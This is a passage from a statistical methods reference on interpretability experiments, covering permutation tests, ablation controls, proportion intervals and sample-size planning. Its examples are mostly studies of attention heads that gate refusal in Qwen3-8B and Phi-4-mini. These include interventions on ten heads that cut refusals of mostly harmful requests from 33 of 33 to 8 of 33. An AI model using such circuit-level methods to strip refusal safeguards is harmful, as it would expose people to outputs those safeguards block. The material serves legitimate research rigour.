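Frank tested the stability of both rankings by redrawing the 24 pairs 2,000 times and comparing each resampled top ten with the original. The mean Jaccard index was 0.66 for attribution and 0.92 for directional intervention. Two top tens that share eight heads have an index of 8/12 = 0.67, so the attribution list typically changed by about two heads. The 5th percentile for directional intervention was 0.82, the index for nine shared heads, so at least 95 per cent of its resampled lists differed from the original by at most one head.

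The higher overlap makes directional intervention the more repeatable screen on this kind of prompt, but it doesn't show that the ranking identifies the right heads. Different prompts can also change the list. Across the sets of 24, 32 and 120 pairs, the same three amplifiers ranked highest while ranks 7 to 20 varied. An earlier version of the preprint gives an overlap of 1.0 for the top ten under interchange, but that test covered only ten heads, so every resample had to return the same ten.

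A search on a small sample can select a different head. In Llama-3.2-3B, the search selected L13.H18 with 16 pairs and L27.H1 with 120. Frank gives this as the reason for using at least 120 pairs in the main confirmations.

Interchange gave L17.H17 a necessity of 1.127 per cent and a sufficiency of 0.336 per cent, the strongest combination among the ten heads tested.

### The paired sign-flip test

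Frank's significance test relies on symmetry. If swapping a head's activation has no systematic effect, a pair that shows an effect of +0.3 could just as easily have shown −0.3. Randomly reversing the signs of the pairs' effects therefore generates the results that chance alone could produce.

The eight losses in the earlier example were 0.9, 1.4, 0.3, 2.1, 1.2, −0.2, 1.7 and 0.6, with a sum of 8.0. Eight numbers allow 2⁸ = 256 sign patterns. Only two give a sum of at least 8.0: the observed pattern and the all-positive one, which sums to 8.4. The one-sided p-value is 2/256, or 0.008.

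Frank's version has to handle two effects and ten heads at once. For each head, the test statistic is

T = max(mean necessity, 0) × max(mean sufficiency, 0)

so a head gets a positive score only if both means are positive. The test then takes these steps:

1. Compute T for each of the ten heads from the 120 pairs.
2. Draw a random sign for each pair, and multiply all of that pair's effects by it: the necessity and sufficiency of every head.
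3. Recompute T for each head, and record both the value for L17.H17 and the largest value among the ten.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times.
5. Count how many of the recorded values match or exceed the observed T of L17.H17.

Using the same sign for all of a pair's effects preserves the correlations between them. An unusual pair that affects several heads together in the real data also does so in the random draws.

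Recording the largest value corrects for having picked the best of ten heads. Even if no head mattered, the highest of ten scores would tend to exceed the score of a head chosen in advance, so the correction compares the highest observed score with the highest scores that arise by chance. A Bonferroni correction would instead multiply the p-value by ten, which is needlessly strict when the heads' effects are correlated.

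The observed T was 9.18 × 10⁻⁴. The average under random signs was 1.32 × 10⁻⁵ for L17.H17 alone and 2.22 × 10⁻⁵ for the largest of the ten, and no draw reached the observed value in either comparison. If b of the B draws reach it, the add-one p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(B + 1)

With b = 0 and B = 10,000, this gives a p-value of 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. The extra 1 counts the observed data as one of the possible sign patterns, so the p-value can't be zero. The two comparisons have the same p-value only because both reached the smallest value that 10,000 draws allow.

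### What the p-value doesn't cover

The test assumes that the pairs are independent. If pairs on the same topic tend to have similar effects, drawing one sign per topic is safer. Fifteen topics still allow 32,768 sign patterns, enough for a small p-value. The test also assumes that the values would be symmetric around zero if there were no real effect. Skewed effects can violate this, though the problem usually matters less for a mean over 120 pairs than for a mean over ten. The sample size should be fixed in advance, because repeatedly checking the result while adding pairs requires a different calculation.

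A low p-value for the product of the two means is evidence that the head has necessity or sufficiency, but not necessarily both, because the random signs simulate a head with neither. Suppose a head's mean necessity is 10 standard errors above zero and its mean sufficiency is only 0.5 standard errors above zero. If the two are uncorrelated, the product would still have a p-value below 0.001 (calculated for this reference), although the sufficiency is well within the range of noise. To show that both effects exist, an experimenter should test each mean separately and report the larger p-value.

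The correction for ten heads also doesn't cover the other 1,142. If the ten candidates were selected using separate data, the test is still valid for those ten, but it can't establish that L17.H17 is the strongest gate in the model. Attribution ranked L17.H17 low, so the early screens could easily have missed other heads like it. Frank therefore calls L17.H17 the strongest of the ten candidates tested.

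According to Frank, interchange takes about 4 × n × K forward passes for K heads and n pairs. Testing all 1,152 heads on 120 pairs would therefore need about 553,000 passes, compared with 4,800 for ten heads. The maximum-statistic test would work the same way, but the maximum expected by chance would be higher with more heads.

### How precise the one per cent is

The average of T under random signs gives a rough estimate of how much the effects vary between pairs (the calculations in this part were made for this reference). Under random signs, each mean varies around zero by about one standard error. If necessity and sufficiency are uncorrelated, the average of T equals the product of their standard errors divided by 2π. For L17.H17, this gives an estimated product of 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ for the standard errors. The observed T is 11 times this product, so the two means are, in geometric average,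 about √11 = 3.3 standard errors above zero.

With 120 pairs, 3.3 standard errors correspond to a coefficient of variation (CV) of about 3. The CV would be about 1.6 if the two effects were perfectly correlated, and above 3 if the correlation were negative.

At a CV of 3, the earlier table gives 73 items for an 80 per cent chance of establishing the sign of one effect. The 120 pairs are enough, but 24 would give only about a one-in-three chance. The size of the effect is much less certain. The 95 per cent interval for the necessity would run from roughly 0.5 to 1.7 per cent, and narrowing it to plus or minus 10 per cent of the mean would take about 3,500 pairs. A search of all 1,152 heads, with a Bonferroni correction, would need about 220 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting one such effect.

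Ranking the heads is even harder. Frank gives L22.H7 a necessity of about 0.8 per cent, roughly 0.3 percentage points below L17.H17. If both heads' effects have a standard deviation of 3.4 points and a correlation of 0.8, detecting this difference with 80 per cent power takes about 400 pairs, or about 2,000 if the effects are uncorrelated. L17.H17 may well have a real effect without having the largest necessity of the ten heads.

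### Why the largest effect is usually too large

Choosing the head with the highest measured effect favours heads whose sampling errors are positive. The chosen head's measured effect is therefore too high on average, even if every measurement is unbiased.

Suppose all ten heads had a true necessity of 0.5 per cent, with independent errors and a standard deviation of 3.4 points between pairs. With 24 pairs, the standard error would be 0.69 points. The largest of ten independent normal errors averages 1.54 standard errors, so the highest estimate would average about 1.6 per cent, three times the true effect. With 120 pairs, the standard error would fall to 0.31 points, but the highest estimate would still average about 1.0 per cent. The exaggeration is smaller if the heads' errors are positively correlated or if one head has a much larger true effect than the others.

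The maximum-statistic test corrects the p-value for this selection, but not the estimate. The usual remedy is to choose the head on one set of pairs and measure its effect on another, so that the errors that contributed to its selection don't affect the second measurement.

Frank's two stages could work this way, but the paper doesn't say whether the 120 pairs include the original 24. If they do, a fifth of the confirmation data was also used to choose the head. In the example above, selection on the 24 pairs would inflate the winner's estimate on those pairs by about 1.1 points, and the estimate from all 120 by about 0.2 points. The p-value would also be somewhat too low. Measuring the head on only the other 96 pairs would remove the problem, but the confidence interval would be about 12 per cent wider.

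### Comparing the head with random heads

The sign-flip test addresses sampling noise, the possibility that the mean effect would disappear on other pairs. It doesn't show whether the effect is specific to this head, because a random head could also have a small, repeatable effect.

Frank's knockout experiment comes closer to testing this. Frank sets the output of L17.H17 to zero and measures the change in what later heads contribute to refusal. On 120 pairs, the contributions of five of the six later heads fell by 5 to 26 per cent, and that of the sixth, L22.H6, rose by 10 per cent. The 95 per cent intervals for all five reductions exclude zero, two of them narrowly. Three of the five reductions would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for six heads (calculated for this reference from the published intervals).

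These intervals still don't show what an arbitrary head would do, so Frank also knocked out ten randomly chosen heads at similar depths, using 20 pairs. The gate suppressed the later heads by 10.51 per cent on average. The random heads suppressed them by 3.91 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.09 and a maximum of 7.66. More than a third of the gate's effect is therefore no more than a typical head in that part of the network produces. (An earlier version of the preprint gives this comparison in a paragraph about Phi-4-mini, a smaller model from Microsoft, so it may concern that model's gate and not L17.H17.)

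The gate lies (10.51 − 3.91)/2.09 = 3.2 standard deviations above the random mean. If the effects of random heads were normally distributed with a known mean and standard deviation, the one-sided p-value would be below 0.001. But both were estimated from only ten heads, and allowing for this with Student's t distribution raises the p-value to about 0.007. This still depends on the effects being normally distributed. Ten heads are too few to check that, and effects in neural networks often have a few extreme values.

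A rank-based p-value avoids the assumption. If the gate were an ordinary head, it and the ten random heads would be equally likely to have the largest effect, so the gate would come first with probability 1/11, or 0.09. That is the lowest p-value possible with ten random heads, however strongly the gate suppresses the later heads. Using 19 random heads would lower the minimum to 1/20 = 0.05, and using 99 would lower it to 0.01. For L17.H17, an experimenter could use the 31 other heads in its layer, with a minimum of 1/32 = 0.03.

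The experiment has two sample sizes, the number of pairs and the number of comparison heads. Increasing the number of pairs from 20 to 120 would make the estimate of each head's effect more precise. It might also reduce the spread among the random heads, since part of that spread is sampling noise. But the smallest possible rank-based p-value would still be 1/11, because it depends only on the number of comparison heads.

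### When ablations differ in size

Random heads aren't a fully fair comparison if the gate normally has a larger output. Zeroing a head with a large output disturbs the network more, whatever information the head carries. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe how the size of an intervention varies even for a single component. They place every replacement value v on a scale defined by a matched pair:

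dose = 2 × (m − v)/d

where m is the midpoint between the component's activations on the two prompts, and d is its activation on the partner prompt minus its normal activation. The normal value has a dose of +1, the midpoint 0 and the partner's value −1.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on one prompt and 1 on its partner. The midpoint is 2 and d is −2, so zero ablation has a dose of 2 × (2 − 0)/(−2) = −2, well beyond the partner's value. On another pair, with activations of 0.5 and −1.5, zero ablation has a dose of +0.5 and removes only part of the difference. Zero ablation moves the activation six times as far from its normal value on the first pair as on the second.

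Ahmad and colleagues studied four language models as they judged whether statements were true or false. They changed a few important neurons in each model by different amounts, or doses, and measured how the contributions of later components responded. For 68 of 81 later components, the response had a reliable slope and was close to a straight line at doses between −1 and +1. Lines fitted to the responses at −1, 0 and +1 predicted those at −0.5 and +0.5 with a median error of 9 per cent of each component's range.

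On this scale, swapping in the partner's activation always has a dose of −1, so Frank's interchange is better calibrated than the zero knockout. But a swap can still change one head's activation much more than another's, and comparing heads doesn't correct for this.

### Size-matched perturbations in MambaVision

A more direct control disturbs the same place in the network by the same amount but scrambles the information. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) applies this control to MambaVision, a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks. Mamba blocks process an image as a sequence of patches and carry a running summary from one patch to the next.

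Kousar and Zia first applied mean ablation to one block at a time, using 256 reference images. Mean ablation is equivalent to adding a perturbation, the average output minus the normal output, to the block's normal output. As a control, they added the same perturbation with its values shuffled between channels, the separate numbers that make up the output. The shuffled perturbation has the same size and is added at the same place, but it no longer corresponds to what the block computed. They used ten shuffles for each block, applied each one identically to every image, and averaged the results.

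They evaluated each intervention on the same 50,000 images and defined the content effect as

content effect = accuracy with the shuffled perturbation − accuracy with the real ablation

A positive value means that losing the block's information does more damage than an arbitrary disturbance of the same size.

In the smallest model, MambaVision-T, the real ablations lowered accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points per block, compared with 0.35 for the shuffled perturbations. The mean content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.044 to +0.016. After a pilot and before the main runs, Kousar and Zia had decided to treat any effect within 0.10 points of zero as equivalent to no effect. The whole interval lies inside that range, which is stronger evidence of similarity than a non-significant difference alone.

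Block L2B4 shows how a standard ablation can mislead. Removing it lowered the score by 1.13 points, the most of any block in MambaVision-T, and the paired test against the unmodified model gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁸. But the shuffled perturbations, which were equally large but had scrambled content, lowered the score by 1.30 points. The drop from removing the block is therefore real, but it isn't evidence that the block computes something important. Block L3B3 was the only one in this model with a clear positive content effect. Its real ablation lowered the score by 0.23 points, and the shuffled perturbations lowered it by only 0.04.

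Kousar and Zia ran the same test on two image models without Mamba blocks to check that it could detect content. They also calculated a content share, which is the root-mean-square content effect, corrected for sampling noise, divided by the root-mean-square damage. It is 0 if shuffled perturbations reproduce the damage of every block, and 1 if the content effects are as large as the damage.

| Model | Mean damage per block (points) | Blocks with a clear content effect | Content share |
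|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 1 of 12 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | 2 of 12 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | 1 of 15 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 8 of 12 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 7 of 12 | 0.91 |

In DeiT-Small, real ablations did up to 4.2 points more damage than shuffled ones, so the test can detect content effects. But the absolute effects make MambaVision look more unusual than it is. A block whose removal does 0.1 points of damage can hardly have a content effect of 1 point, and content accounts for about the same share of the damage in MambaVision-T as in Swin-T. The more cautious conclusion is that removing a single block from MambaVision does little damage, and that most of this damage depends on the size and position of the disturbance.

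Averaging over blocks can also hide content effects. In Swin-T, six blocks were worse under the real ablation and two were worse under the shuffled one. These differences partly cancelled, leaving an average of only 0.07 points, so the individual block results are needed alongside the pooled one.

The choice of shuffles adds its own sampling noise, which using more images would not reduce. In MambaVision-B, the estimated content effects of three blocks were 0.12 to 0.14 points with one shuffle, but only 0.00 to 0.09 with ten. The estimate for the first block of Swin-T dropped from 1.65 points to 0.32. The damage to that block had a standard deviation of 1.32 points between shuffles, so even the average of ten has a standard error of 0.42 (calculated for this reference), which is larger than the remaining effect.

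Shuffling can also be too disruptive, because it can move large values into channels that normally hold small ones. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, shuffled perturbations caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. As a check, Kousar and Zia kept every value in its channel but reversed the signs of about half of them. This changes the perturbation itself, unlike Frank's test, which reverses the signs of measured effects. For MambaVision-T, the result was nearly the same as with shuffling, with a mean content effect of −0.005 points. The check is weaker than shuffling because about half of the channels keep their real perturbation.

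A block with no content effect of its own may still carry information jointly with others. Removing all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T lowered performance by 20.6 points, seven times the sum of the drops from removing each block alone. Shuffled perturbations of the same blocks lowered it by 7.8 points, even when each stage of the network used a single shuffle to keep the perturbations aligned. The remaining 12.8 points depend on what the blocks compute together.

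These results come from image classifiers and whole blocks, so they don't show what share of L17.H17's effect is specific to its content. The shuffled control would be easy to add to Frank's experiment. It matters more for the sufficiency test, which only requires the control answer to become less likely after its own prompt, because almost any disturbance could cause that. Random damage is unlikely to pass the necessity test, which requires the control answer to become more likely after a sensitive prompt. Frank's scheme also uses the 0.336 per cent to distinguish L17.H17 from an amplifier. Repeating the sufficiency test with 19 shuffled versions of the head's perturbation would take 2,280 patched runs on the 120 pairs, and would allow a rank-based p-value as low as 0.05.

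## Comparing groups: refusal by topic and by head group

The 120 prompt pairs used to calculate L17.H17's 1 per cent cover 15 topics in Chinese politics, with eight pairs on each. An average over all of them can't show whether the model treats the topics alike. Frank also had Qwen3-8B answer the 120 sensitive prompts without any intervention, and three language models labelled each answer by majority vote. Qwen3-8B refused 9 of the 120, or 7.5 per cent. It refused all eight prompts about Tiananmen Square and one about Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, but none on the other 13 topics.

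The overall rate of 7.5 per cent is a poor guide to any single topic. If topic made no difference, the chance of eight of the nine refusals being on one topic would be below one in a billion (calculated for this reference, as are the intervals and p-values below that don't come from Frank). Refusal clearly depends on topic, but with only eight prompts per topic, the rate on each is very uncertain.

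### What eight out of eight shows

The usual 95 per cent interval for a proportion p is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For eight refusals out of eight, p is 1 and the interval has zero width. The bootstrap has the same problem, because every resample also contains eight refusals.

The exact interval, also called Clopper-Pearson, instead finds the true rates that could plausibly have produced the result. If the model refused a proportion r of all such questions, it would refuse eight out of eight with probability r⁸. The lower limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 2.5 per cent:

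r = 0.025^(1/8) = 0.63

The model may therefore refuse as few as 63 per cent of questions about Tiananmen Square. By the same reasoning, a topic with no refusals out of eight could have a true refusal rate of up to 37 per cent. The table compares five methods.

| Method | 8 of 8 refused | 1 of 8 refused |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 100% to 100% | −10% to 35% |
| Bootstrap | 100% to 100% | 0% to 38% |
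| Wilson | 68% to 100% | 2% to 47% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 66% to 99.7% | 3% to 48% |
| Exact | 63% to 100% | 0.3% to 53% |

The Wilson interval uses the standard error implied by each candidate rate, not the one estimated from the sample. The Bayesian interval comes from using the data to update a prior in which every rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using the normal approximation for small tests. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the approximation for large samples. In simulated tests with known true rates, the approximation's 95 per cent interval contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time, even with 100 questions. They recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval over the exact interval, which is wider than necessary. Their main simulation favours the Bayesian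 interval because it draws the true rates from the uniform distribution that the interval assumes. With other distributions, the Bayesian interval generally still did at least as well as the normal approximation.

All of these methods need far more than eight prompts to estimate a rate precisely. Even if the model refused every prompt, the exact lower limit would not reach 90 per cent until there were 36 prompts. Pooling topics gives a more precise estimate only of their average rate. The 13 topics without refusals total 104 prompts, which puts their average rate below about 3.5 per cent, but any one of them could still have a much higher rate.

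The right sample size also depends on whether the claim concerns these 15 topics or Chinese politics in general. Treating the 120 prompts as independent gives the overall rate a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. If the 15 topics are a sample from a larger set, the standard error is calculated from the spread of the 15 topic rates and rises to 6.7 points. Writing more questions about the same topics would barely reduce this larger standard error.

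How the answers are labelled could matter more than any of this. In a separate run on 120 political prompts, an automated check found 9 refusals, while two human raters marked 22 and 44. Both raters also marked all nine as refusals, so the check's errors were mainly missed refusals. If the same happened in the run by topic, some of the 13 zeros may be wrong.

### One head, one layer or several layers

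A second comparison is between groups of attention heads in Phi-4-mini. Frank intervened on different groups and generated answers to 120 prompts, mostly harmful requests, under each of six conditions. Two human raters, who didn't know which condition each response came from, scored 198 of the 720 responses, 33 per condition. They agreed on 194, and a third rater settled the other four. Frank identifies head L13.H7 as the model's gate.

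| Heads changed | Refusals | Difference (points) | 95% interval | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33/33 | – | – | – |
| L13.H7 alone | 32/33 | −3.0 | −15.3 to +7.7 | 1.0 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30/33 | −9.1 | −23.6 to +2.9 | 0.72 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30/33 | −9.1 | −23.6 to +2.9 | 0.72 |
| Ten heads across layers | 8/33 | −75.8 | −87.2 to −56.0 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Mixed group of 26 heads | 14/33 | −57.6 | −72.8 to −37.8 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ |

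The intervals use Newcombe's method, which combines a Wilson interval for each condition. For 32 refusals out of 33, the Wilson interval runs from 84.7 to 99.5 per cent, which is 12.3 points below the observed 97.0 per cent and 2.5 points above it. For 33 out of 33, it runs from 89.6 to 100 per cent. The lower limit for the difference assumes a lower rate with the head changed and a higher rate without. Since the baseline rate can't exceed the observed 100 per cent, this gives −3.0 − 12.3 = −15.3. The upper limit assumes the reverse:

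−3.0 + √(2.5² + 10.4²) = +7.7

The normal approximation would give −8.9 to +2.8, because it treats the baseline rate as exactly 100 per cent.

The result for L13.H7 is compatible with both no effect and a drop of 15 points, so Frank calls it inconclusive, along with the results for the two single-layer groups. In a similar test, Gemma-2-2B refused 30 out of 30 times before the intervention and 29 out of 30 times after it. Frank lists this as a negative result, but its interval is just as wide, from −16.7 to +8.3 points.

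The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which calculates how the refusals would be distributed between conditions if the intervention made no difference. If one of the 66 responses is a non-refusal, it has to fall in one condition or the other, so the p-value is 1. If there are three non-refusals, the chance that all three fall in the same condition is 0.24.

Holm's correction then adjusts for the five comparisons by multiplying the smallest p-value by five, the next by four, and so on. Each corrected value must be at least as large as the one before it. The p-value of 0.24 is the third smallest, so it becomes 0.72. The correction should cover every comparison the experimenter looked at. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, corrects for all pairs by default, which would mean 15 comparisons for Frank's six conditions. The two large drops would easily remain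 significant after that correction.

Changing ten heads had a larger measured effect than changing 26, but the difference between 8 refusals out of 33 and 14 out of 33 has a p-value of about 0.2. The data therefore don't show that the ten-head intervention is stronger.

### Repeating the comparison on the same prompts

The six sets of 33 responses don't all come from the same prompts, so a difference between conditions could partly reflect easier or harder requests. Frank checked this with McNemar's test on the prompts that each condition shared with the baseline. The test uses only prompts whose outcomes differed between the two conditions. If the intervention had no effect, each of those outcomes would be equally likely to change in either direction.

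For the ten heads across layers, 15 prompts had a scored response in both conditions. Eleven changed from refusal to non-refusal and none changed the other way. The two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)¹¹ = 0.00098, or 0.0039 after Holm's correction. For the group of 26 heads, 15 of the 25 prompts scored in both conditions changed, all from refusal to non-refusal, and the corrected p-value is 0.0003.

The absence of reversals is uninformative here because the model refused every baseline prompt, so none could change from non-refusal to refusal. Pairing doesn't make the estimate more precise either, because a baseline score that is always 1 has no covariance with the other scores. The check is still useful because it rules out a difference in prompts as the explanation.

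One remaining weakness is that the smaller design, with 33 responses per condition, was chosen after the first rater had attempted 320 of the 720 responses and someone had seen that rater's total counts. The responses were selected without using their labels or text. Choosing a sample size after seeing some results can turn a borderline effect into a significant one, but it is very unlikely to produce a drop of 76 points.

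### The smallest drop that 33 responses can detect

A test with 33 responses per condition can easily miss a moderate effect. Against a baseline of 33 refusals out of 33, five non-refusals give a Fisher p-value of 0.053 and six give 0.024, so the difference is significant only if the intervention produces at least six. An intervention that lowers the true refusal rate from 100 to 77 per cent has an 80 per cent chance of producing that many, so the smallest drop the experiment can reliably detect is about 23 points. With a Bonferroni correction for five comparisons, the threshold rises to eight non-refusals and the smallest detectable drop to about 30 points.

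The simplest normal approximation gives a more optimistic answer of 19 points, because it is inaccurate for rates near 100 per cent. *evalci* uses a normal approximation for its power calculations but also offers simulation, which is safer in cases like this one.

Detecting a true drop of 3 points, the size observed for L13.H7, would take about 260 responses per condition. The set has fewer than half that many prompts, so scoring all 720 responses wouldn't have been enough. Miller recommends calculating the minimum detectable effect before running a test of fixed size, to decide whether the test is worth running. Here, that calculation would have shown that only interventions with large effects had much chance of a clear result.

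### How many items a difference between groups needs

For effects measured on a continuous scale, such as a change in loss, the sample-size formula for separating two edges also works for two groups. The groups contain different items, so their effects are uncorrelated. If the standard deviation is σ in both groups, the variance in the formula is 2σ². To detect a true difference of δ with 80 per cent power, each group needs

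n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

or about 15.7 × σ²/δ². Using matched pairs as items lowers σ without removing the factor of 2.

Estimating the difference between the means of two halves of a sample takes four times as many items as estimating the overall mean with the same precision. With N items, the overall mean has a variance of σ²/N. Each half has only N/2 items, so its mean has a variance of 2σ²/N, and the difference between the two means has a variance of 4σ²/N, which doubles the standard error. For an edge with a CV of 0.5, estimating the mean effect to within 10 per cent takes 97 items. Estimating the difference between two halves to within the same absolute margin takes 386 items, 193 in each half.

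Comparing groups often takes even more items, because differences between groups tend to be smaller than the mean effect. If the difference is half as large as the mean effect, detecting it takes 16 times as many items as detecting the mean effect.

L17.H17, for example, has a weak effect, with a mean necessity of 1.127 per cent. At its estimated CV of about 3, just over 70 pairs are enough to detect that mean. If the true necessity were 1.41 per cent on one group of topics and 0.85 per cent on another, detecting the difference would take about 565 pairs in each group. With eight pairs per topic, the smallest detectable difference between two topics is about 4.8 percentage points, more than four times the head's mean necessity.

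### The median split: 1.84 against 2.22

Frank reports one such comparison, between prompts where MLP layers contribute a high share of the refusal signal and prompts where they contribute a low share. Splitting the 120 prompts at the median share puts 61 in the high-share group and 59 in the low-share group. The mean absolute necessity of L17.H17 was 1.84 in the high-share group and 2.22 in the low-share group. These values measure change along a fixed direction inside the model, so they aren't comparable with the 1.127 per cent.

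It would be natural to read this as evidence that the head matters less where the MLP layers contribute more. But Frank gives no standard deviations or intervals, and the difference of 0.38 could easily be noise. To call the groups different, the 95 per cent interval for the difference would have to exclude zero, so its half-width would have to be below 0.38. That requires a standard error below 0.38/1.96 = 0.19. For groups of 61 and 59, the standard error is

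σ × √(1/61 + 1/59) = 0.183σ

so σ would have to be below about 1.06, which corresponds to a CV of about 0.5.

The true σ is probably higher. If the signed effects were normally distributed around zero, their absolute values would have a CV of 0.76 and a standard deviation of about 1.5. The interval for the difference would then run from −0.93 to +0.17, and detecting a true difference of 0.38 with 80 per cent power would require about 255 prompts per group. The CV could be lower if most of the effects have the same sign, so σ can only be determined from the per-prompt data.

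Frank concludes more modestly that a larger MLP share doesn't eliminate the head's effect, but the two averages aren't enough to support even this. A mean of absolute values is above zero for any head whose replacement changes the measurement at all, in either direction. Measuring random heads on the same 61 prompts would show how large the value is for an ordinary head.

Splitting at the median also discards information. It treats a prompt just above the median as different from one just below it, but the same as the prompt with the highest share. Regressing each prompt's effect on its MLP share would keep that information. If the shares are normally distributed and the effect changes linearly with them, a median split of 120 prompts is about as precise as a regression on 76.

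Neither analysis would show that the MLP share itself causes a difference. The share varies with topic, from about 23 per cent on the mixed set of prompts to 61 per cent on prompts about a single topic. The two halves may therefore contain different topics, which could cause the difference instead. Comparing high-share and low-share prompts within each topic would separate the two explanations, but with only eight prompts per topic, the comparison would be weak.

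### Significant in one group but not in another

A common mistake is to conclude that two groups differ because separate tests find a significant effect in one but not the other. One of Frank's experiments shows the problem. He added a vector to the model's activations on the control prompts to push the model towards refusal, then counted refusals by topic. At strong settings, the model refused 6 of 8 prompts about Xinjiang and 4 of 8 about the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system. The Hong Kong category never reached refusal, taken here as 0 of 8.

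Xinjiang differs significantly from Hong Kong (Fisher p = 0.007), while the Great Firewall does not (p = 0.077). This doesn't show that Xinjiang and the Great Firewall differ from each other, because comparing Xinjiang's 6 of 8 directly with the Great Firewall's 4 of 8 gives p = 0.61.

The same thing happens with means. Suppose a head has an effect of 1.0 on one group of prompts and 0.6 on another, each with a standard error of 0.4. The first effect is 2.5 standard errors above zero and the second is 1.5, so only the first is significant. But the difference between the two effects is 0.4, with a standard error of √(0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.57, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.7 to +1.5.

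Separate intervals for two heads measured on the same prompts don't contain enough information to test the difference between the heads. In Phi-4-mini, knocking out the gate changed the refusal contribution of one later head, L26.H9, by −0.192 (interval −0.386 to −0.049) and that of another, L27.H19, by −0.015 (interval −0.063 to +0.032). If the two changes are uncorrelated across prompts, their difference of 0.177 has a standard error of about 0.09, which makes it borderline significant. An interval computed from the per-prompt differences would test the difference directly.

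The two large drops in refusal in Phi-4-mini do pass a direct test. Changing ten heads across layers left 8 refusals out of 33, compared with 32 out of 33 when only L13.H7 was changed. This difference is far too large to be sampling noise.

### Dividing prompts between groups

The best way to divide a fixed number of prompts between groups depends on the quantity being estimated. Suppose 90 per cent of a population of prompts concerns ordinary topics and 10 per cent concerns sensitive ones. The per-item effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 for ordinary topics and 1.5 for sensitive ones, and the experimenter can run 120 prompts.

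Proportional allocation follows the population and takes 108 ordinary prompts and 12 sensitive ones. Equal allocation takes 60 of each. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, minimises the standard error of the overall mean by making the sample from each stratum, or group of prompts with a shared property, proportional to

population share × standard deviation

These products are 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, so the strata get 90 and 30 prompts. To minimise the standard error of the difference between strata instead, the experimenter should allocate prompts in proportion to the standard deviations alone, which gives 30 and 90.

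| Allocation | Ordinary | Sensitive | Standard error of overall mean | Standard error of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 108 | 12 | 0.061 | 0.436 |
| Equal | 60 | 60 | 0.061 | 0.204 |
| Neyman | 90 | 30 | 0.055 | 0.279 |
| By standard deviation only | 30 | 90 | 0.084 | 0.183 |

Neyman allocation improves the estimate of the overall mean only slightly, and proportional allocation makes the estimated difference between groups more than twice as uncertain as equal allocation does. Equal allocation is a sensible default for an experimenter who wants both estimates and doesn't know the standard deviations.

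Unless the allocation is proportional, estimating the overall mean requires weights. In this example, the estimate is 0.9 times the ordinary mean plus 0.1 times the sensitive mean. A plain average of 60 ordinary and 60 sensitive prompts would give the sensitive ones five times their proper weight. Frank's eight prompts per topic are an equal allocation, so the 7.5 per cent refusal rate applies to a population where all 15 topics are equally common. If half of users' questions were about Tiananmen Square, the same topic rates would imply an overall rate of at least 50 per cent.

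Neyman allocation can also fail badly when the standard deviations come from a small pilot with yes-or-no outcomes. For a refusal rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is zero when a topic has no refusals or only refusals. If Frank's counts are used as a pilot, Falun Gong is the only topic with an estimated standard deviation above zero, so the formula would assign it the entire next sample. A simple remedy is to add one imaginary refusal and one imaginary non-refusal to each topic before estimating p, which gives the mean of the Bayesian posterior that Bowyer and colleagues recommend. Out of 120 new prompts, Falun Gong would then get about 10 and every other topic about 8, almost the same as Frank's equal allocation.

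## Prompts that share a template

The sample-size formulas so far assume that every item is an independent draw from the population. But interpretability researchers often make their prompts by filling a template, such as "Then, [A] and [B] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". Ten templates with 100 sets of fillers each give 1,000 prompts. If a component matters more in one template than in the others, all 100 prompts from that template tend to show larger effects, so the average depends heavily on which ten templates the experimenter wrote.

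### The design effect

Suppose the per-item effects vary for two reasons. Templates differ in their mean effect, with variance τ², and items differ from the mean of their own template, with variance σ². The correlation between two items from the same template is then

ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

With k templates of m items each, the differences between templates average out over only k draws, while the differences between items average out over all km:

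variance of the mean = τ²/k + σ²/(km)

If s² is the total variance, then τ² = ρs² and σ² = (1 − ρ)s², which gives

variance of the mean = s²/(km) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The term s²/(km) would be the variance if the items were independent. The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is called the design effect, and dividing the number of items by it gives the effective sample size. The table assumes ρ = 0.3. Calculations below without a named source were made for this report.

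| Templates | Items per template | Total items | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 3.7 | 27 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 30.7 | 33 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 300.7 | 33 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.7 | 270 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

When prompts that share a template have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, going from 100 prompts to 10,000 with the same ten templates adds the equivalent of about six independent items. As the number of prompts per template grows, the effective sample size approaches but never exceeds k/ρ, where k is the number of templates. Here that limit is 10/0.3 = 33.3. Estimating an edge with a coefficient of variation of 0.5 to within 10 per cent requires 97 independent items, so at ρ = 0.3 the experimenter needs at least 29 templates, however many prompts each one produces.

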